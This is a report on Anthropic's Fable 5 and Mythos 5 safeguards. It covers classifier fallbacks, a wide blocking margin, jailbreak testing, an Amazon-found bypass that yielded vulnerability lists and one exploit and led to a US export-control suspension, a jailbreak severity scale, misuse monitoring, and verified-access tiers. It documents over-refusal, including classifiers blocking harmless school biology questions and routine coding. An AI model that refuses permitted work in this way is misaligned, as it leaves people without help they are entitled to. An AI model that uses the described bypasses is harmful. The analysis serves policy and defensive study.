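Anthropic restricted the Mythos class to selected defenders for only two months. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Claude Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing, is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only the safeguards therefore kept the public from the full abilities of a class of model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell in April. Three days after the launch, Anthropic switched off both models in response to a US government order.

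### A weaker model answers

According to Anthropic, Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. When a classifier detects such a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, answers instead and the user gets a notice. (Anthropic also limited help with developing advanced AI models, at first without telling users, as Fortune (2026) reported.)

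This fallback makes the classifiers' mistakes less harmful. A programmer with a harmless question still gets a competent answer, though not the best one Anthropic could give. A criminal gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which adds almost no marginal risk because anyone could already use that model. A false positive does less damage than an outright refusal would, so Anthropic could accept more of them.

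Anthropic designed the cybersecurity classifiers to block exploit writing and other stages of an attack, such as exploring a network and moving from one computer to the next, because Mythos-class models can do these too. In tests where nobody tried to get around the classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of biology questions related to weapons. It no longer trusted this approach, partly because the new models could do real scientific work. In one test, models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models without specific training for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's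 *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose, for example, that people send a million requests about computer security, and 1,000 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 2% of the harmless ones lets 50 harmful requests through and blocks about 20,000 harmless ones. If Anthropic widens the margin, the classifier might catch 99% of the harmful requests but block 10% of the harmless ones. It would then let only ten harmful requests through but block about 100,000 harmless ones. Under either setting,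 nearly all the blocked requests are harmless.

The margin also defends against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks are narrow, meaning they unblock only one behaviour. If the line is far enough from the dangerous requests, a narrow jailbreak may get past it and still reach only harmless material.

In July Anthropic published the four categories it uses to decide what the cybersecurity classifiers should block:

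| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
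| Benign | Debugging, installing fixes, analysing logs | Allow, though some fall within the margin |

Penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, is in the second category because only the permission distinguishes it from a crime. The rule on software flaws is harder to apply. Fable 5 was supposed to find only flaws that other models could also find. When a user asks it to check some code, nobody yet knows whether the code's flaws are ones other models could find, so a classifier can't determine this from the request.

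### Who ran into the blocks

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This average includes people writing marketing copy or planning holidays, as well as those working in biology or security. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, acknowledged that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate work would go to Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

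An independent pseudonymous tester, seconds0, gave 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test to Fable 5. The classifiers blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject are too few for precise rates, but a classifier that blocks school biology more often than virology is badly calibrated.

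The blocks also made the model hard to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% with the safeguards on. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 handled itself, 17.6% for tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a weighted average of the other two, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, three times the maximum rate that Anthropic gave for ordinary sessions. Agents may trigger the classifiers more often because they read and write so much during a task, but this exam may also contain unusually many sensitive subjects.

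### What the tests before launch showed

Anthropic's main claim was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, even though outside testers working for rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours looking. Other organisations that Anthropic hired had also failed to find one on long agent tasks, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. One outside partner sent single requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

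These are good results, but 1,000 hours is only what 25 people work in a week, and Anthropic was about to offer the model to hundreds of millions of people. The single-request test also leaves out attacks split into many steps. Anthropic did run an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns and start again when blocked. Fable 5 resisted it better than earlier public models, but most of the attacker's tasks were simple, and some were as trivial as encrypting files on a remote server.

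Anthropic expected people to find jailbreaks eventually. It aimed to make the serious ones so slow and expensive to develop that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them on a large scale.

### Thirty days of records

Detecting such attacks requires records, so Anthropic began keeping all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services. To recognise an attack split into separate requests, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, an investigator may need to compare requests from several days.

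The rule mainly affected business customers, some of whom don't want a supplier to keep any of their data. Anthropic promised to use the records only for safety, log every time an employee looked at them, and delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. It acknowledged that the rule had real downsides for its relationships with customers.

Anthropic also needs to pick out suspicious conversations from such a large volume. One method, used since June, is to have Claude assess each conversation immediately after it responds. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system adds a short instruction and Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful,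 and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also flagged 1% of harmless conversations.

The method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. But the percentages measure agreement with another AI system, and both systems could overlook the same attack. A 1% error rate would also produce 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations, so the urgency score matters.

### Nineteen days offline

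On 11 June, two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy told the White House that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, cite a person familiar with the discussions who said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. According to The Decoder, executives of other technology companies also raised concerns.

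Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took part in tense calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic refused, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June it received an export-control directive.

The directive suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier AI model. It also warns companies to check for indirect access. A sales program or coding tool that automatically sends requests to the newest Claude model could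 unintentionally give a foreign employee access.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Customers could still use its other models. A developer that had already verified its users might have kept serving Americans. But know-your-customer checks don't necessarily establish citizenship, and checking hundreds of millions of people would take an enormous amount of work.

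Nationality is also a poor predictor of who will misuse an agent. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly as written, it would have cut off a French hospital's security team from Fable 5 but not an American extortionist. The order makes more sense as a measure against foreign governments, although their hackers can use stolen American accounts.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

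### The government's case and Anthropic's

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The dispute was about how much this would help an attacker.

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had issued the order reluctantly. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* quotes this account and cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, though it was unclear what evidence supported this. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls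 on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the controls.

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing they did not already have. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws as minor, simple and previously known. The company also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases of frontier models, because every developer's safeguards can be bypassed in some narrow way. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The directive gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence.

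Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that two weeks of further checks found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the findings.

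The published evidence favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from Anthropic. The government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check its view. Anthropic's first statement did not mention the exploit code, which made the incident sound milder than it did in the later statement.

A more important uncertainty is whether the same technique could have produced something worse. Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one exploit, which shows that this exploit was harmless to release, but not that Fable 5 would have produced nothing worse if somebody had used the technique on a harder target. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work and exposed none of Fable 5's unique abilities, but its two posts on the suspension do not describe a test on harder targets.

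On 12 June officials could not have known the answer either. They knew that Anthropic had withheld this class of model two months earlier because of its hacking ability, and that a credible company had got past the safeguards in two days. Those facts made a short pause defensible, particularly since a hosted model can be switched back on. The order's scope and the lack of a written explanation are harder to defend. If several weaker models could produce the same results, a few days of joint testing should have shown it.

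### The price of the settlement

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that within days of Fable 5's return, users complained that coding had become more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, blocking it did little to stop attackers. The main benefit was that the government lifted the order, but the blocking made work harder for honest programmers.

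### Scoring a jailbreak

The company and the government had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic therefore began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain.** How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- **Breadth.** On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work?
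- **Ease of weaponization.** How little effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability.** How easily could an attacker find or obtain the technique?

The sum determines one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the result, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

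The scale rates the Amazon technique very differently depending on whose account is correct. Anthropic says weaker models could do everything in the report, which would make the capability gain zero and the jailbreak CJS-0. The government says the technique unlocked dangerous capabilities, which would put the gain above zero and make the other three scores count. Breadth looks low to moderate, because the researchers found several flaws but the model demonstrated an exploit for only one. Ease of weaponization could be fairly high, since the prompts apparently resembled ordinary defensive work. Discoverability is probably high too, because Amazon's researchers found the technique within two days of the public release, although they didn't publish it.

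With the scale, the two sides would have seen that they were disagreeing about capability gain, though this would not have settled the dispute by itself. They could then have tested for that gain directly by trying the technique on targets that weaker models could not handle.

Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before anyone else could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The zero rule is reasonable for a single flaw, but it has the usual problem of marginal risk, since more and more jailbreaks will score zero as competitors release stronger models.

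It also matters who does the scoring, because a developer whose model is under suspicion has a strong interest in scoring the capability gain as zero, and only the developer can remove the safeguards to see what the model could have done. Anthropic has invited criticism of the draft, opened a channel for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and set up a team to monitor important reports around the clock. An outside body such as CAISI would be a more credible judge in a dispute with the government.

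### Government testing before release

The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but officials and Anthropic had not agreed on what kind of finding would justify withdrawing the model.

On 2 June, a week before the launch, an executive order set out the administration's approach to advanced AI and security. Among other things, it established a clearinghouse through which government agencies handle information about software vulnerabilities. Ten days later the administration used export controls instead, which suggests that officials did not yet have a practical way to deal with a disputed release under the order.

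Anthropic made more specific commitments when the controls ended. For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help them. It will also tell the government about significant jailbreaks and let officials test the fixes. Early access to the safeguards matters as much as early access to the model, because the dispute over Fable 5 was about whether its safeguards worked.

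The government also required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that the order against Anthropic had created a "de-facto licensing regime", since companies would no longer risk defying the White House. An administration official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* argues that any such review should at least follow a predictable process, so companies know what standards they must meet.

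The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could find failures that a test of the finished model would miss, such as classifiers that don't run on some of a company's traffic. But the accord creates no legal duty to pass a test before release.

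### Fewer blocks in later versions

Anthropic has since reduced false positives considerably. In August it rewrote the rules for the biology classifier and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could then help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists benefited much less from the change.

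Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards, partly because Anthropic now allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still blocked it from doing penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws.

Most of what Amazon's researchers had obtained by bypassing the safeguards before the June suspension was a list of vulnerabilities. Three months later, this change let any user get such a list by asking, though exploit code would still have been blocked. The change also means that the 60% reduction doesn't measure accuracy alone, since some requests got through because Anthropic had decided to stop blocking them.

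The system card for Fable 5.1 adds that Anthropic widened the safety margin again because the model was better at hacking. The new classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they triggered more often than those on Opus 5. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is a weaker assurance than its statement in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. On Anthropic's severity scale, a jailbreak can be highly severe without being critical.

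Anthropic also relaxed the 30-day rule for businesses. It has developed a system that stores the records in the customer's cloud account, where the customer's staff normally do any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without any data retention. These changes meet a reasonable privacy demand, and a company whose access key has been stolen has good reason to investigate. But a customer that is misusing the model will not report itself, so Anthropic has to rely more on automatic detection in such cases.

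Fable 5.2, the latest version, came out on 9 November. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. The earlier 60% reduction in cybersecurity blocks was for Claude Code, while this one also covered Anthropic's other products, so the two may not be comparable. If they are, about a sixth of the original cybersecurity blocks remain.

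Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. They still block requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, which Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 answers instead. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says organisations that do this work can apply to use Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programmes.

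## OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for verified security professionals

Claude Fable 5.2 passes requests for penetration testing and exploit writing to a weaker model, regardless of who asks. Security professionals need another way to get help with this work, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer one. Those who prove their identity and profession get access to a model that refuses fewer requests.

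### Why the companies check the person

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the dual-use problem as the reason. Defenders and attackers can word a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" identically, so a better classifier wouldn't help.

In an invented example, 1,000 people ask an agent to write the same exploit, and 100 of them are criminals. A filter that checks only the request must allow all of the requests or none. If the developer asks for identity documents and proof of professional work, perhaps 720 of the 900 honest people will apply and pass, along with five criminals who have good forgeries or real jobs in the industry. Criminals would then make up 0.7% of the people with access, down from 10%, but 180 honest people would not get access. The five criminals who pass would probably be among the most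 capable of the 100.

A verified identity is weak evidence of a user's purpose, since criminals can also have valid passports. Verification mainly makes it harder for banned users to return with new accounts, because the developer can ban them by name. It also deters people who don't want to plan a crime under their own name, but it hardly deters a spy whose government issues the documents. To judge purpose, the developer needs other evidence, such as a professional certificate or a client reference, though even these show what a person usually does rather than what they currently intend.

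*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino et al., 2025), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls the general strategy differential access, which means giving defenders an advantage over attackers by giving them more access. The report describes three approaches of increasing strictness. A developer can promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones by varying it by user, and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default. Even under the strictest approach, some defenders should get access so that they can prepare for adversaries with similar tools.

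Anthropic now does something like all three. It scans open-source projects for free, gives more capable tools to security teams it has vetted, and reserves its least restricted access for a small group that tests systems such as power grids.

Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Yet in October, while announcing further help for defenders, Anthropic (2026) conceded that cyber risk had not fallen enough.

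### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Individuals could verify their identity, and research teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it was expanding its programme for verified security professionals to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much narrower release. Users in OpenAI's highest tier could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse security work less often. It could also look for flaws in compiled programs without their source code.

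In May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, which CyberScoop described as a more open but still gated alternative to Mythos. It combined OpenAI's models with Codex, the company's programming agent. In August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) sets out:

- **Daybreak Blue** gives approved users general-purpose models with fewer blocks on defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a fix works.
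- **Daybreak Red** adds specialised models for work closer to a real attack, such as writing exploits and testing systems with the owner's permission.

Many defenders were facing high refusal rates at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Blue was meant to help most of them, but it has not kept up with newer models. By the end of November, it reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several earlier models, but normally not on GPT-6 Astra and not at all on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which required Red.

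This matters most to people who work alone. In August, OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals as well as organisations. It now accepts applications for Red only from organisations, although a few individuals may have access as an exception. An independent researcher can therefore use OpenAI's newest model or get reduced refusals, but usually not both.

The most recent specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November and requires separate approval on top of Red. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits researchers set for a test.

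### One request at different tiers

OpenAI has published several examples of how the same request fares at different levels of access. The first two in this table come from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), which predates the names Blue and Red, and the third from the August announcement:

| Request | Ordinary user | Verified defender | Most permissive tier |
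|---|---|---|---|
| Write an exploit for a published flaw | Blocks the request or offers safer help, such as a version scanner | Writes and documents it | No example published |
| Run that exploit on a live server | No example published | Refuses, but offers to check systems the user owns | Builds the attack and tries it on a practice server |
| Write a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts browser cookies | Refuses | Refuses | Writes it |

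In the second example, the user supplied only a web address. Nothing in the request showed that the user was allowed to attack that server, so the earlier check on the user was the only safeguard.

OpenAI also measured how often its models complete advanced requests, such as to bypass a login or chain several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only with Red, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

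Blue made so little difference because OpenAI has two layers of protection. It removes the classifiers around the model for Blue users, but the model itself still refuses the most aggressive requests, and OpenAI had to train another model to get past those refusals. Blue may still be useful for ordinary defensive work, which is its purpose and which the test left out. But the 2% figure does suggest that a thief would get little direct help with an advanced attack from a stolen Blue account, and far more from a stolen Red one.

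The specialised models are not always more skilled. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on the standard version of ExploitBench and in a test of how well models find and report flaws. Red members largely get permission to use abilities that the ordinary model already has.

### Identity checks and hardware keys

Individuals who apply to OpenAI must show a government identity document and pass know-your-customer checks. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also considers other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device, and that the identity company Persona runs the verification. Applicants must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They promise to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

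A criminal who can't pass the checks may try to steal an account from someone who has. OpenAI announced that from September individual members would need a hardware security key, a small device that they plug into a computer or hold against a phone. When the user logs in, the website sends a challenge, which the key signs using a secret that never leaves the device. A fake login page therefore can't collect the secret and use it later, as it could with a password.

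OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October to comply. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. Members who remove their last qualifying key or turn off the required security settings can lose their approval and have to verify their identity again.

Organisations follow a different process, in which an administrator decides which staff get access and the reduced refusals are off by default. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also verifies the organisation's security setup and accepts programs' requests only from approved internet addresses.

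### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October, Anthropic ran two separate programmes. Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos, while the original Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) combined them on 6 October into one programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the rules:

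| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, detecting attacks, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
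| Main evidence | Identity or business check and a description of the work | Proof of a real testing team, such as accreditation, certificates or redacted reports | Authority to test such systems and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| User limit | None by default for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overload a service to take it offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The last rule stops only criminals careless enough to state their intent. The others are more useful because few honest testers need to do these things to a real target.

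The security requirements become stricter with each tier. Defense Access requires a second login step and new API keys at least every seven days. Red Team Access adds company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. Applicants mostly attest to these controls themselves, but Anthropic can enforce some of them. For example, if an organisation on Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

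van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes applying from a private account shortly before the expansion. He is a German blogger who reports security flaws to the people responsible for them. Claude Code had interrupted his session and switched to an older model, although he wasn't planning anything offensive. He suspects that the classifier may have reacted to something the model had read. To apply, he showed official photo identification, filled in a form about his work, and pointed to his blog and public profiles. He thought the barrier was right and would have worried more if there had been none.

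At that time, the application portal listed basic penetration testing and red teaming among the programme's uses. Penetration testing now falls under Red Team Access, which individuals can't apply for. An individual researcher who applies today can use stronger models than van de Meer could have, but for a narrower range of work.

### Who gets to prompt the model

Approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own code, products and systems, and independent searches for flaws under a bug bounty's rules (a bug bounty is a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws). Anthropic asks for a separate application before anyone uses this access to serve customers, and its decision depends on what those customers can do.

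The reasoning is in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A person who can prompt a model directly can try to steer it towards an attack. A person who receives only a patch or a security alert has far fewer ways to do so. Anthropic therefore distinguishes three kinds of external use:

- In a **managed service**, the approved firm's staff operate Claude and give the customer finished work that they have reviewed. The customer never sees the model's raw output. Firms can apply for this now.
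- In a **constrained product**, customers use software built for defensive work but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Firms can apply for this with Defense Access, provided that Anthropic can retain the data.
- An **unconstrained product** is anything else, including one that lets customers prompt the model. Anthropic doesn't accept applications for these yet.

Restricting the output reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because attackers can also learn from a patch. A list of flaws in somebody else's code is even more useful to them. But they have to do more of the work, using another model, and can't ask Mythos to try again when an exploit fails.

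OpenAI is stricter and bars members from offering customers access to Daybreak or building it into products for them. It directs firms that want to do either to a separate partner programme.

### A small testing firm applies

Suppose a two-year-old firm with six employees and no formal accreditation tests the networks of local businesses. It wants Claude to write exploits, so it needs Red Team Access.

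The firm must apply from an Enterprise or developer account, since the cheaper Team plan qualifies only for Defense Access. An administrator gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and has identification ready. The firm confirms that it meets the security requirements, including background checks.

A larger competitor could prove its credentials with one item, such as a testing accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Our firm has neither, so it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. If only one of its testers has a certificate, it will probably have to wait until a second one qualifies.

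While Anthropic reviews the application, the firm can receive Defense Access if it qualifies. It can start analysing malware within days, but it can't use Claude to write exploits yet.

Once Anthropic approves Red Team Access, the six employees can attack their own office network. The access doesn't cover clients' networks, which they test for a living. For that work, they have to register a managed service by explaining who will operate Claude and what clients will receive, naming a security contact, and having a company officer sign off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

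The firm then tests a client's shop website, checks Claude's findings and delivers a report. If it later wants to offer a website where clients can ask Claude about the findings, it has to wait, because that is an unconstrained product. A dashboard that only displays suggested fixes might qualify as a constrained product, but it needs its own approval. If the firm launches either without permission, Anthropic can remove it from the programme.

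The second application makes Anthropic ask who else will benefit from the access, though it may seem unnecessary for a firm whose whole business is testing other people's systems. A single application for testing firms could cover both questions and would save honest applicants some time.

### Verified access for biologists

Researchers can apply for advanced biological capabilities through Anthropic's parallel Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists vetted life scientists and security teams as the model's intended users. The two approvals are separate, so the ordinary blocks on biology still apply to a penetration tester with Red Team Access.

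Many scientists won't need the programme. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, while Fable 5.2, the same model with public safeguards, scored 74.6%. The difference could be much larger in virology or toxicology, which the safeguards target.

OpenAI was already preparing a similar programme for biology when it launched ChatGPT agent. Checking purpose is harder in biology in one respect. A penetration tester can show written permission from the system's owner, but even if a virologist has an institution's approval for a project, that doesn't settle whether a particular question belongs to the project.

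### Stolen and resold accounts

Hardware keys are a good defence against stolen passwords, but they may not stop someone who steals a login token, as the ShinyHunters affiliate did. The token shows that a user has already logged in, so the attacker may not need the key.

Anthropic's seven-day limit on API keys would have shortened the three-week attack with a stolen key, unless the thief could also steal the replacement. The limit would not stop a thief who finishes within a day or two. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access. It recommends instead that programs prove where they are running to receive temporary credentials. That should make stolen credentials much less useful.

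Resale is harder to prevent because the account holder cooperates. A verified researcher could log in with a hardware key and submit requests for paying criminals. OpenAI forbids this, and the researcher would risk losing an account in their own name. Developers can look for an account that suddenly works on unrelated targets at all hours. But a penetration-testing firm with many clients would look similar, and a patient reseller could stay within a normal volume of work.

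### Dishonest insiders

An employee at an approved firm has already passed the checks. Suppose one of our six testers decides to break into the accounts of a company that isn't a client. He types the same sort of request as the day before, but with a different web address.

Training the model to stay within the agreed limits of a test doesn't solve this, because the dishonest employee can lie about the limits. Such training mainly protects clients from an agent that accesses the wrong server by mistake. The user limits help somewhat, since fewer people have access and each organisation can watch them more closely. Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data by default. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes security professionals as accepting closer monitoring in exchange for models without their usual filters.

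Monitoring can reveal an attack, but perhaps only after it has succeeded. A stronger safeguard would be to have the target's owner confirm the test, for instance by placing a code on the server, as website owners already do to prove that they control a domain. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but that confirmation comes from the applicant. Requiring proof from the target's owner would cause delays and wouldn't suit every kind of test, but it still seems worthwhile for attacks on live systems.

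### People the programmes leave out

Independent researchers can apply to both programmes, but only for the lower tier. This is a loss for security, because people working alone find many flaws and have no employer to apply on their behalf. The limit is understandable, since an organisation can supervise its staff and a business registration is harder to fake than a job title. But a skilled researcher with a long public record of responsible reporting may be a safer choice than a year-old company with two certificates.

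Poorer countries are at a disadvantage even where the rules don't mention them. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a compatible hardware key, and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks in-house teams for evidence such as an international security certificate, a published annual report with a cybersecurity section, or a bug bounty that has paid researchers for at least a year. A public hospital with two overworked security specialists may have none of these, although operators of critical infrastructure can instead cite a security obligation in their sector.

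Specialized Access raises another problem because Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. A power company outside the US would have to tell an American agency what it needs to test. Some governments may not allow that, and a company whose government has poor relations with the US probably wouldn't be approved.

Anthropic's best reply is that most defenders don't need direct access. Its public models can already review code and fix known flaws, and it expects Defense Access to be enough for most operators of critical infrastructure. It also offers free scans to open-source projects and has set up a $35 million fund, paid in Claude credits, to help secure them. Security companies are building Mythos into the products they sell, so a hospital could benefit without applying to Anthropic.

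This is a reasonable answer for people who need a patch, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to investigate a new kind of attack, because nobody has built a product for that yet. Not everything is cheap, either. Anthropic's own scanning product with Mythos requires an Enterprise plan.

### Private companies as judges

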